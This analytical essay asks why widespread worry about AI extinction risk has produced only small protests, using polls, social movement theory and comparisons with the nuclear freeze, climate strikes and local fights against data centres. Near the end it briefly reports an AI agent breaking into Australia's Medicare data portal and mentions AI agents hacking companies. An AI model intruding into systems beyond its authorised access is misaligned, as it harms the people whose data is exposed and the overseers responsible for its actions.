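# Why worry about AI risk has not produced mass protest: what social movement research suggests

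## How wide the gap is between worry and protest

Since 2023 a small protest movement has asked companies and governments to slow or stop the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many of its members fear extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. Some researchers at AI companies publicly say they share this fear, and most Americans tell pollsters that it worries them, but very few of those Americans have ever protested about it. Sociologists and political scientists call it mobilisation when people who agree with a cause come to act for it, and much of their research on social movements concerns how rarely this happens.

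In September 2026, Quinnipiac University pollsters asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Seventy-three percent were concerned, with 38 percent answering "very" and 35 percent "somewhat". *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites this result alongside a comparison of five other national surveys, each with a random sample. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October that 64 percent of respondents to a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC thought AI was moving too fast, while only 8 percent thought it was moving too slowly.

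PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, campaigns to pause development of the most capable AI systems. Two people came to its first British protest that year, outside Google DeepMind's London office, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). By the summer of 2025, a PauseAI protest in London could attract a few dozen people. In late February 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google, and the organisers counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion meeting afterwards. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* called it the biggest AI protest yet in the United Kingdom.

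PauseAI's partner for that march was Pull the Plug. Frieda Lurken, who helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, had set it up a few months earlier, according to Transformer. They meant it to be a popular movement. It demands legally binding citizens' assemblies on how AI should develop. In the United States, Stop AI, a group based around San Francisco, has relied more on civil disobedience than on large turnouts, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

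The broadest American attempt came on 20 October 2026, when the nonprofit Irreplaceable called a national walkout to "freeze" AI. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had launched the organisation that August. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed 18 partner organisations, including the Women's March and National Nurses United, and cited the 1982 nuclear freeze march as its model. Rallies took place across 50 cities and college campuses. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, which is about as good a target as the movement has. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) put the crowd at Purchase, a state college north of New York City, at "dozens". KQED gave no national total. If each of the 50 sites had drawn 60 people, the total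 would be 3,000, though a few big rallies elsewhere could have raised it.

London then had two marches in a fortnight, and the crowd counts for both are poor. Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reported "hundreds" at PauseAI's march on the weekend of 21 November. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put the same march at around 1,000, without saying who had counted, and added that PauseAI considered it its largest rally so far. The two reports may well describe the same crowd. On 5 December, according to Mills, hundreds more people marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion organised that march together.

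Even these numbers overstate how many people march because they fear extinction. At the February march, the environment was one of the subjects marchers raised most often with Transformer, and they frequently complained about data centres and their water use. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because they believed AI companies were copying their work. One sign outside OpenAI in October read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Pull The Plug's call for the December march, *Let People Control AI*, listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage. PauseAI's November march is the clearest case of a crowd marching over extinction, and the marchers who spoke to Anadolu Agency talked about little else.

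A general reluctance to protest cannot explain the small crowds either. KQED's *No Kings Draws Crowds With Focus On Early Voting* (2026) reported that on the weekend before the October walkout, thousands of people went to events held by No Kings, the coalition behind the nationwide protests against President Trump. Those events were mostly about getting people to vote early.

### Why agreement rarely becomes action

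In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave the classic reason people stay at home rather than protest. If a movement wins, everyone enjoys the result, including those who did nothing. Each person therefore has a reason to let others do the work, which is known as the free-rider problem.

Someone who considers only their own interest will join a march if *p* × *V* is greater than *c*, where *V* is what the movement's success would be worth to them, *p* is how much their presence raises the chance of success, and *c* is the cost of going, which might be a train fare and a lost Saturday. Suppose someone values their own survival at 10 million dollars and thinks that one more marcher raises the chance of survival by one in ten million. Marching is then worth one dollar to them, which is less than the cost of getting there. A danger as large as extinction makes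 *V* about as big as it can be for a selfish person, but *p* is so small that marching still isn't worth it to them.

Olson concluded that large groups would mostly fail to act on a shared interest unless members are compelled to take part or get a benefit that only participants receive. Taken literally, the theory predicts less protest than actually happens. Hundreds of thousands of people march for causes in which one more person makes no visible difference. Some enjoy the company or would be ashamed not to go. Others count lives besides their own. If *V* includes eight billion people, each valued at the same dollar amount, the march in the example is worth billions of dollars. Olson's argument also applies to a climate march as much as to an AI march, so it helps explain why protesters are always a small share of those who agree, but not why that share is so much smaller for AI.

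In a 1987 article in the *American Sociological Review*, the Dutch social scientists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema divided taking part in a protest into four steps, to show where potential protesters drop out. First, a person must sympathise with the cause. Second, an invitation has to reach them, perhaps through a friend, a leaflet or a notice at church. Third, they must want to go. Fourth, they must overcome any obstacles on the day, such as illness, work or a missed bus.

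They interviewed residents of a community south of Amsterdam about the October 1983 demonstration in The Hague against the placing of American cruise missiles in the Netherlands. Out of every 100 residents, about 75 sympathised with the movement. About 56 of those sympathisers had heard an appeal to take part, nine or ten of those 56 intended to go, and three or four went. The share of residents who went is usually given as about 4 percent.

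The biggest loss came at the third step, among people who agreed with the cause and knew about the event but did not want to go. The demonstration was still a success, even though nineteen out of twenty sympathisers did not attend. About 550,000 people came, again close to 4 percent of a population of some 14 million, making it the largest demonstration the Netherlands had ever seen.

At the Dutch rate of four percent, a protest in the United States would draw more than ten million adults. Unless turnout at the October walkout was far higher than local reports suggest, it was at least a thousand times smaller than that. The general rule that agreement seldom becomes action therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap, and the rest needs an explanation specific to AI or to the groups now organising against it.

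Part of the difference may lie in the first step. The Dutch sympathisers backed a movement with a specific demand, that certain missiles not be deployed. Quinnipiac's 73 percent expressed a worry, and a person can worry about AI while opposing a freeze or without knowing that anyone has proposed one. The 64 percent who think AI is moving too fast are closer to agreeing with the protesters, although that view still falls well short of wanting AI development to stop.

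There is one rough British measure of the later steps. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking into companies and warnings of a 10 percent chance of human extinction within the decade. Two months later the group held its largest march. Even if "tens of thousands" meant only 20,000, and all of the 1,000 or so marchers came from that list, 19 out of 20 people on it stayed away. The comparison is a little unfair to PauseAI, since signing up takes a minute and many who signed must live far from London. But the group could contact these people directly, so at least in this case the obstacle was not a shortage of sympathisers on its mailing list.

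### How deep the worry goes

Answering a poll takes little effort, and the Quinnipiac question was only about whether *future* systems *could potentially* threaten survival. Someone who thinks the danger remote could honestly answer "somewhat concerned". Figures are smaller when a question offers a middle option or measures strong feeling. When Pew Research Center asked in June 2026 about the growing use of AI in daily life, 37 percent said they were equally concerned and excited. In an Ipsos survey that October, which Roser also cites, 17 percent called AI an "extremely bad" thing for society. Seventeen percent of American adults is still over 40 million people, and it is probably a better estimate of the pool of potential protesters than 73 percent.

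Strong worry also divides the parties more than mild worry does. In Pew's survey, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited, a gap of seven points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that in September 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious", a gap of 24 points. The questions differ, so the gaps are not strictly comparable. Still, an organiser who expects equal support from both parties because the headline polls look bipartisan may be disappointed.

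Worry and turnout have not risen together. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, then stayed flat and was again 52 percent in June 2026. During those three flat years, PauseAI's London protests grew from two people to several hundred. Pew's question is about AI in daily life, so it may miss a rise in fear of extinction. But most of the rise in general concern came before the protests grew.

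Another way to gauge worry about AI is to see whether people mention it unprompted. In the summer of 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) estimated from the replies that 9 percent of the public would name AI, compared with 58 percent for climate change, 42 percent for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 25 percent for asteroids and other cosmic events. When the polling firm YouGov had shown Britons a list of threats the year before, 17 percent picked AI or robots. AI's lower share without a list is more striking because most other threats that appeared in both polls had a higher share without one. Those shares may have been higher because people named three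 threats when they wrote their own answers but ticked only about two when given a list.

Elsey and Moss suggest two possible reasons, and call both speculative. People may not think of AI as a way for humanity to end until someone suggests it, at which point it seems plausible. Or they may think of it but keep quiet because it sounds silly. An interview from the November 2026 march gives the second explanation some support. Chris, a 33-year-old protester, told Anadolu Agency that the danger sounded crazy and like science fiction before he described it. If marchers feel they have to apologise for the idea, people at home may find it even harder to raise with a friend, and an invitation from a friend is one of the main ways people end up at a protest.

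The 9 percent figure predates the news of September 2026, and the same question would very likely produce a higher figure today. The survey is still useful for showing the size of the effect, since mentions of AI nearly doubled when AI appeared on a list.

Rankings would be better evidence than either kind of question, because people have limited time to protest. The AP-NORC poll provides some of this evidence. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and equally many want it to prioritise protecting workers. About half said the same of promoting innovation, according to Ortutay and Sanders. However, respondents could call all of these goals important, and nobody had to rank AI against other issues such as food prices. One truck driver in rural Minnesota told the reporters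 that their top concern was job losses, including the loss of their own job. Data centres also figured in major races before the November elections. Fear of extinction has to compete for attention with fears about how the same technology will affect people's jobs and neighbourhoods.

### Five conditions for a movement

Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, has listed five conditions a movement needs before it can grow, and has applied them to AI in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* The article's most recent example of resistance to AI is the Hollywood strikes of 2023, so its conclusions about AI predate the marches in London, and they hold up less well than the five conditions.

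- **Grievances.** People must feel that someone is doing a wrong to them or to others they care about. Social Change Lab judged that the harms of AI were too scattered and too abstract for this, and that people were more infatuated with AI than afraid of it. Pew's figures contradict the last part, since the worried have outnumbered the excited by about five to one since 2023.
- **Trigger events.** A sudden, visible event draws attention to a problem and gives people a reason to act now. The article's examples are the Chernobyl disaster and the murder of George Floyd, and it stresses that such events mostly amplify movements that already exist.
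- **Leaders and narratives.** Somebody has to join scattered complaints into one story. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, warned that AI might end humanity, and within days the news had moved on.
- **Resources.** Movements run on money, networks and press attention, and here the opponent is the technology industry.
- **Political opportunities.** These are conditions outside a movement, such as divided leaders or a coming vote, that make protest more likely to start or succeed. Social Change Lab saw an opening in the growing pressure to regulate large technology companies, and an obstacle in the industry's lobbying.

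This list is easy to misuse, because almost any movement that stayed small will turn out in hindsight to have lacked one of the five conditions. The article also does not say how much of each is enough, or whether plenty of one can make up for a shortage of another. The list is more useful for sorting the rival explanations for the lack of mass protest. Some people think the problem is the first condition, and that extinction is a bad grievance because it is too remote and nobody is clearly to blame. Others think the grievance is good enough, but that the movement has lacked a trigger event and the organisation to exploit one. A third group doubts that mass participation is necessary, and often cites the 3.5 percent rule, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's observation that nonviolent campaigns almost always succeeded once their peak participation passed that share of the population.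 In the United States that would be about twelve million people.

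## The view that AI risk is the wrong kind of grievance

Some researchers and campaigners think protests about AI risk are small because of the nature of the risk itself. They argue that extinction makes a poor grievance because nobody has suffered it yet, no single company or official is plainly responsible for it, and many people doubt that anyone can stop it. A person could therefore accept every argument about the danger and still see no point in protesting.

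### A harm that is abstract and in the future

In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a preregistered randomised trial to test which harms from AI make people willing to act. It had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act on them. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*, an essay by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, gives the main results. Environmental harms scored highest, at 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

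The top score of 100 suggests that the researchers set the strongest harm at 100 and scaled the others against it. If so, a score of 14 means that extinction moved readers far less than environmental harm did, not that 14 percent of them were willing to act. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had also signed a real petition for AI regulation. That figure covers everyone in the study, so it can't show whether people who had read about extinction signed less often.

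Around the same time, Transformer reported that Social Change Lab had also found autonomous weapons to be the issue most likely to make the public view AI as a threat. This is consistent with the high score for environmental harms, because people can see a threat without being willing to act on it. Similarly, job loss is the harm people mention first in many surveys, according to the essay, but it scored well below the environment in the trial.

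Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act when a harm was already happening, and when it affected others they cared about. The essay concludes that a hypothetical superintelligence in 2030 meets none of these conditions. That seems too strong about harm to others, since extinction would kill everyone's children, but few people are angry about something that has not happened.

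Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, put a similar question to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the strongest and the weakest as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents respondents from rating everything highly, which respondents to the AP-NORC poll could do.

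Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. They did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth of six, which may matter for a movement that hopes to recruit students.

A forced ranking has to put some message last, even if every message on the list would persuade people. It also can't show how many people would sign anything, let alone march. Jobs came first in the American experiment but scored a middling 58 in the British one. The American experiment didn't include the environment as a theme, so that theme could not have come first there. But extinction did badly in both countries, with different researchers using different methods, so the result is hard to dismiss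 as a quirk of one study.

The sponsors had uses in mind for these results. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Social Change Lab's director sought money for message tests and promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. The director also warned that messages that work in a controlled setting might not mobilise anyone outside it. Two of the American study's four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. Their paper recommends campaigning on jobs and children, so the result suits their strategy. But a group that worries about AI safety would presumably have been just as glad to learn that the public responds to warnings of extinction.

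Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction may do so badly partly because people avoid thinking about their own death. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. People would therefore notice a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" but then dismiss it. But the evidence for the theory is weaker than the paper implies. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Richard Klein and colleagues had 21 laboratories repeat one of the theory's classic experiments, and they did not find the expected effect of thinking about death.

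Another reason the paper gives is that people have a poor grasp of exponential growth. Something that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year, but most people guess far less, so forecasts in which AI systems help build better AI systems sound unrealistic to them. The paper's last reason is that people engage more with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Google searches give this idea some support. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the public warnings and summits of 2023. They rose in August 2025, when the news widely covered a loss that parents could imagine in their own families, the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT.

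Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Some evidence also counts against the mechanisms. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an earlier experiment in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was hypothetical and set in the future, while the stories it beat came from real news reports. Perhaps a future harm can move people if they can picture it, and extinction's vagueness is a bigger obstacle than its distance in time.

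Fear of death can't be the whole explanation either, because millions of people have marched about climate change despite similar fears. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab says that AI and climate campaigners both deal with "things which are too terrifying to contemplate".

### Nobody in particular to blame

Although messages about jobs did best in the American message test, people in the focus groups rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. The sociologist William Gamson described this reaction in *Talking Politics* (1992), a study of conversations among working people in the Boston area. Gamson argued that people need an "injustice frame" before they will act together, meaning that they see a hardship as a wrong done by particular people and are angry about it. People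 who blame the same hardship on abstract forces, such as the market or technological change, tend to accept it.

The political scientist Debra Javeline tested a related idea in Russia, where millions of workers went unpaid for months in the 1990s. Most did not protest. It was hard to know whom to blame, because factory managers could blame local officials or customers who had not paid, and local officials could blame Moscow. In "The Role of Blame in Collective Action" (2003), Javeline used a survey of about 2,000 Russian adults to show that those who named a particular person or body as responsible for the nonpayment and able to end it protested more than those who did not.

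The survey can't establish whether blame or protest came first, and some Russians may have learned whom to blame by going to a protest. The case is still useful for thinking about AI because the workers had a concrete and immediate grievance, their unpaid wages, yet most of them did not protest.

Blame for the dangers of AI is also easy to pass on. Executives can argue that if their company stopped, a less careful rival would take the lead. US officials can say the same about China. Governments can leave safety to the companies, which employ most of the experts, and the companies can reply that making rules is the government's job. Many of the people a movement would need to recruit also use chatbots every day and like them, which makes it awkward to treat their makers as villains.

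Liking AI may be less of an obstacle to protest than it seems. In surveys across five countries, the Seismic Foundation identified a group it calls "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people who use AI avidly and trust it more than average. They are also very worried about its risks, especially to their jobs, and protest much more often than their fellow citizens.

The public also has someone to blame. *UK AI Compass*, a report on British attitudes, finds people wary of letting "a handful of Silicon Valley companies" shape the country's future. Pull The Plug's *About Us* describes the group's opponents in almost the same words. Protesters in London and San Francisco stood outside the offices of those they held responsible.

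However, they lack a target that could end the danger alone. A Russian employer with money in the bank could have paid its workers. If OpenAI closed, its competitors would carry on, and even the American government could not stop a Chinese laboratory by passing a law. Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, told the February march that countries would have to cooperate, as they had over nuclear weapons. She may well be right, but that means the crowd stands outside one company's office to demand an agreement among governments. The companies are responsible for the harm in Javeline's sense, but ending it would mostly require several governments to act together.

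### Doubt that anyone can stop it

People who know whom to blame may still think protest is useless. Social psychologists use the term "collective efficacy" for the belief that people can change the outcome by acting together. The opposite belief, fatalism, is that the outcome is settled whatever people do.

The standard evidence comes from a 2008 article in *Psychological Bulletin*, in which Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears pooled 182 effects from earlier studies of collective action. They found that collective action had an average correlation of about 0.35 with a sense of injustice, 0.34 with collective efficacy and 0.38 with identification with a group. Each of the three still predicted collective action after they controlled for the other two. A correlation of 0.34 is respectable for psychology, but it accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation between people.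 Many of the studies also measured what people intended to do rather than what they did.

They also found that injustice and efficacy predicted action better for what they called incidental disadvantages, such as a planned factory closure, than for lasting structural ones, such as discrimination. Group identity predicted action for both. People who fear extinction from AI have no obvious group to identify with, because everyone is a potential victim. A nurse or an illustrator whose work AI threatens belongs to a profession, and often a union, that existed before the threat.

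Survey evidence on whether people think AI is unstoppable is mostly indirect. In June 2026 the polling company Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 British adults for a report on resistance to AI. According to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, 70 percent said it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. A person can believe that and still think Parliament could regulate AI, just as people can't avoid breathing polluted air but governments can clean it up. The same survey found that 42 percent deliberately limit their use of AI, which suggests they are not complete fatalists.

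Campaigners are more certain that fatalism is a problem. Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, blames technological determinism, the idea that technology arrives and society then adapts to it, for making a choice look inevitable. Waging Nonviolence's *10 reasons to resist AI* calls inevitability a bluff by the companies, which stand to lose huge investments if people stop believing it. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that the American government could stop the race to superintelligent AI without much difficulty if that were truly its top priority, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it and they need extraordinarily complex hardware costing tens of billions of dollars. In Wiblin's view, though, what is missing is for most people to consider the issue extremely important. That is a different problem from fatalism, and telling people that they have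 power would not solve it.

An experiment on support for protest rights gives better evidence that hope can change behaviour. Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, showed 3,493 British adults either one of five kinds of message about protest rights or an unrelated text. One kind gave concrete examples of protests that had worked, such as a campaign that kept a hospital's emergency department open. Only these messages increased the share of people who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their member of parliament, by two percentage points, but they changed attitudes to protest rights the least. Messages about companies using the courts to shut down protest changed attitudes to the current restrictions most, mainly by making people angry, but did not measurably increase clicks.

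This fits the idea that people need hope as well as a grievance. But two points is a small effect, and clicking a link takes much less effort than travelling to a march. The same research found that 73 percent of Britons think protest rarely, if ever, makes a difference. Such doubts must reduce turnout for every cause, including those that have drawn huge crowds to central London. Fatalism could explain why AI protests in particular are small only if people were more fatalistic about AI than about other issues, and none of these surveys compares the two.

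*Why do people protest?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 60 years of research that poses the largest challenge to this line of explanation. The review found that social connections and an interest in politics drive participation more than personal grievances, anger or mistrust of the government do. If that is right, campaigners could find an ideal grievance and still fail to draw a crowd, because the people who shared it would not know anyone who was going.

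### Data centres as a comparison

Opposition to data centres, the large buildings of computers that run AI, is a useful comparison because it concerns the same industry. A data centre may raise a household's electricity bill, use local water and hum all night. Residents can identify the developer, and a council or local voters can refuse permission. In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, Daisy Maldonado ran for local office for the first time, campaigning against Project Jupiter, a $165 billion data centre.

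Opponents of data centres have won many local fights. Their campaigns stopped or delayed 156 billion dollars of projects in 2025, according to Waging Nonviolence, which counted at least 142 groups in 24 states. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* gives later figures of more than 800 groups in 49 states, and a further 130 billion dollars of construction blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. In November 2026, American voters opposed data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

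The essay compares PauseAI's 300 marchers in February with a petition of more than 1,800 signatures that stopped a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. It treats the difference as behavioural proof of what Social Change Lab found in its trial. But signing is much easier than marching, and PauseAI has collected tens of thousands of sign-ups online, so counting signatures would make extinction look like the stronger cause. The ballot results have the same weakness, because voting against a data centre takes only a few seconds for someone already in the polling booth. Town halls are a fairer comparison because people have to turn up, and some meetings about data centres have had to move outdoors to fit everyone in.

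Even a fair comparison could not isolate the effect of the grievance. Neighbours who oppose a data centre often already know one another through schools or churches. They can attend a hearing ten minutes from home, and they know when the decision will be made. A person in the same town who fears extinction may know nobody else who does, and the nearest march could be hundreds of miles away. Both Dolan's account of social connections and the grievance view would therefore predict the local campaigns' success, which probably owes something to both factors.

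If near and local harms mobilise people better, campaigners worried about extinction might try to build a movement on them. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research institute critical of the industry, makes a similar case for its own aims in the institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, arguing that AI has to register as something that affects people's material lives. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and children could lead to independent audits and safety testing before release, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They cite environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy, but they call the comparison a heuristic and not a prediction. Legislators might just as well respond to the anger with age limits for chatbots and go no further.

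A resident who opposes a data centre because of the water it would use gets everything they asked for if the developer builds it in another state. The same computers would then train the same models. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, warns that safety advocates could not control a popular movement once they had built it, and this difference in goals is one way they might lose control. But delaying a data centre can slow AI development even if its opponents have never thought about extinction, provided the developer can't quickly find another site.

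## The view that a trigger event and organisation are missing

Past protests over nuclear war and climate change are the main support for the view that AI protest lacks a trigger event and organisation, rather than a good enough grievance. They count against the explanation that the danger from AI is too remote to produce mass protest. About a million people gathered in New York in 1982 to demand an end to the arms race, although the superpowers had never fought a nuclear war. Millions of students went on strike over climate change in 2019, when most of the damage from it still lay ahead.

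### The nuclear freeze and the climate strikes

*Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) recommends the nuclear freeze movement as a model for people who want to stop AI companies from replacing human workers. That movement followed the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", a four-page document published in 1980 by Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT. It demanded that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. Forsberg had noticed that most people avoided campaigns against single weapons, which involved technical arguments and asked one side to act alone. A freeze would bind both sides and was easy to explain.

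Peace activists in Massachusetts put the idea to voters that November in three state senate districts. Fifty-nine percent voted in favour, even though Ronald Reagan carried the districts. Similar ballot questions then went before about a third of the American electorate and passed almost everywhere they appeared.

These activists could draw on organisations much older than the freeze. Quakers and other pacifists had campaigned against the bomb since the 1950s, and churches had members, halls and newsletters in every town. Lovely cites the historian Henry Maar, who concluded that religious groups were the movement's most significant backers and called the Catholic bishops its "moral backbone". Labour unions and retired admirals joined too. The Reagan administration was also frightening people by talking as if the country could survive a nuclear war. One defence official said that "everybody's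 going to make it if there are enough shovels to go around", meaning shovels to dig shelters. On 12 June 1982, during a United Nations special session on disarmament, about a million people marched to Central Park in what was then the largest protest in American history.

In *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), the sociologist David Meyer asked why the nuclear freeze movement took off in the early 1980s, although Soviet bombs had threatened Americans for three decades. His answer was a slightly paradoxical kind of political opportunity. Arms control experts who had advised earlier governments lost their influence as policy became more aggressive, so they took their case to the public, and their support brought the movement credibility, money and press attention. Meyer explains the movement's decline in a similar way. Once Reagan returned to negotiations and Congress took up a weakened version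 of the freeze proposal, many moderates went back to ordinary politics.

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a nuclear freeze. In 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution, the Senate rejected one, and in November the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe. A year later Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. But Reagan had begun to say that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and in 1987 he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that abolished a class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit for this, while others give more to Gorbachev.

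Irreplaceable's walkout page gives a shorter version, in which a million people filled Central Park "and Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". This account omits the five years between the march and the treaty, which included 1983, one of the tensest years of the Cold War. Campaigners who expect dangerous AI within a few years would find a similar delay alarming.

The freeze's demand may be easier to copy than its timing. Stop the AI Race, one of Irreplaceable's partners, wants the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause development if every other major lab credibly does the same. Sloan (2026) writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that this demand was the reason for joining the group's July march in San Francisco, and that a march against AI in general would not have had the same appeal. Like the freeze, the demand removes the excuse that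 a rival would carry on.

Climate protest grew much more slowly. The NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress in 1988 that global warming had begun, but hundreds of thousands of people did not march about it in New York until 2014. Greta Thunberg first sat outside the Swedish parliament in 2018, and a year later organisers counted over six million people in a single week of strikes. Social Change Lab's article in Waging Nonviolence stresses that the strikes followed decades of grassroots activism. At the climate movement's pace, an AI movement that began in 2023 would still be small. The freeze grew from a pamphlet to a million people in only about two years, but it had those older organisations to build on.

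Neither comparison settles the argument about grievances. The protesters in Central Park in 1982 had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and many had practised hiding under a school desk. Sweden had just had its worst wildfires in modern times when Thunberg began to protest. In both cases people feared a bigger version of something that had already happened, whereas AI has caused no obvious smaller version of extinction. The cases show that a mostly future harm can produce mass protest, but perhaps only when some of the harm has already happened. Another difference is that members of the public use AI themselves, for help with homework for example, and they never used nuclear weapons.

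### How trigger events work

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied what policy scholars call focusing events, such as oil spills and earthquakes. He defined these as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or suggest worse harm to come, with the harm concentrated in one place or group of people. The public and officials must also learn of the event at almost the same time, which gives those in charge little chance to prepare their own account.

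Such an event helps people who already want change, because they can point to it as proof that they were right. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups used the spill to press for a new law on oil pollution, which Congress passed the following year after more than a decade of deadlock. Hurricanes often did more damage, but Birkland found few organised citizens' groups ready to use them to demand new policy.

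Local opposition can also appear quickly where there was little before. Few residents near Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, had opposed it before one of its reactors partly melted down in March 1979. Within weeks, residents had formed several protest groups. The sociologist Edward Walsh, who studied these communities, called the accident a "suddenly imposed grievance" in a 1981 article in *Social Problems*. But the new groups had help from antinuclear campaigners already active in the region. Walsh and Rex Warland later found that most residents who opposed restarting the plant gave the groups neither time nor money.

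The Fukushima disaster in Japan comes closer to a natural experiment, because people around the world saw the same accident on television. On 12 March 2011, the day after the tsunami struck the plant, about 60,000 Germans formed a 45-kilometre human chain between Stuttgart and a nuclear power station. Campaigners had planned the chain before the accident to protest against Chancellor Angela Merkel's decision to keep Germany's reactors running longer. Two weeks later, by the organisers' count, 250,000 people marched in four German cities. That summer the German parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022. People in France and the United States, which had many more reactors, held only small protests in response to the accident.

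The usual explanation for the difference is that Germany had had a strong antinuclear movement since the 1970s. But Germany also had an unpopular new nuclear policy and an important state election due that month, so the comparison can't separate the effect of organisation from that of political opportunity.

An event can trigger protest against a technology it did not involve. In 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, and in 1997 scientists in Scotland presented Dolly, a cloned sheep. Neither event involved genetically modified crops, which were just arriving in European shops, but both made people less willing to trust experts who called such food safe. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to modified crops rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 33 to 51 percent in Britain and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece. Environmental groups had been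 warning about the crops since the 1980s, and more people now listened. Supermarkets removed the products, and European governments blocked new approvals for several years.

The case is encouraging for AI campaigners who have no AI disaster to point to, but it is weak evidence about what draws large crowds. The protests of the late 1990s involved small groups and clever stunts, and there seems to have been no march of tens of thousands. A trigger event can evidently change opinion and policy without having much effect on turnout.

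### Trigger events for AI in 2026

In June 2025 Social Change Lab wrote in Waging Nonviolence that AI had not yet had a trigger event. It suggested that one might be an autonomous weapon going badly wrong, a disastrous decision in a hospital, sudden mass unemployment or a data breach that exposed millions of people. Something somewhat like the data breach happened a year later, when an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

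The breach was a poor focusing event by Birkland's definition. It was unusual and suggested worse to come, but it did little visible harm, and nobody could watch it happen on television. The Australian government heard about it three months after OpenAI's agent had broken in.

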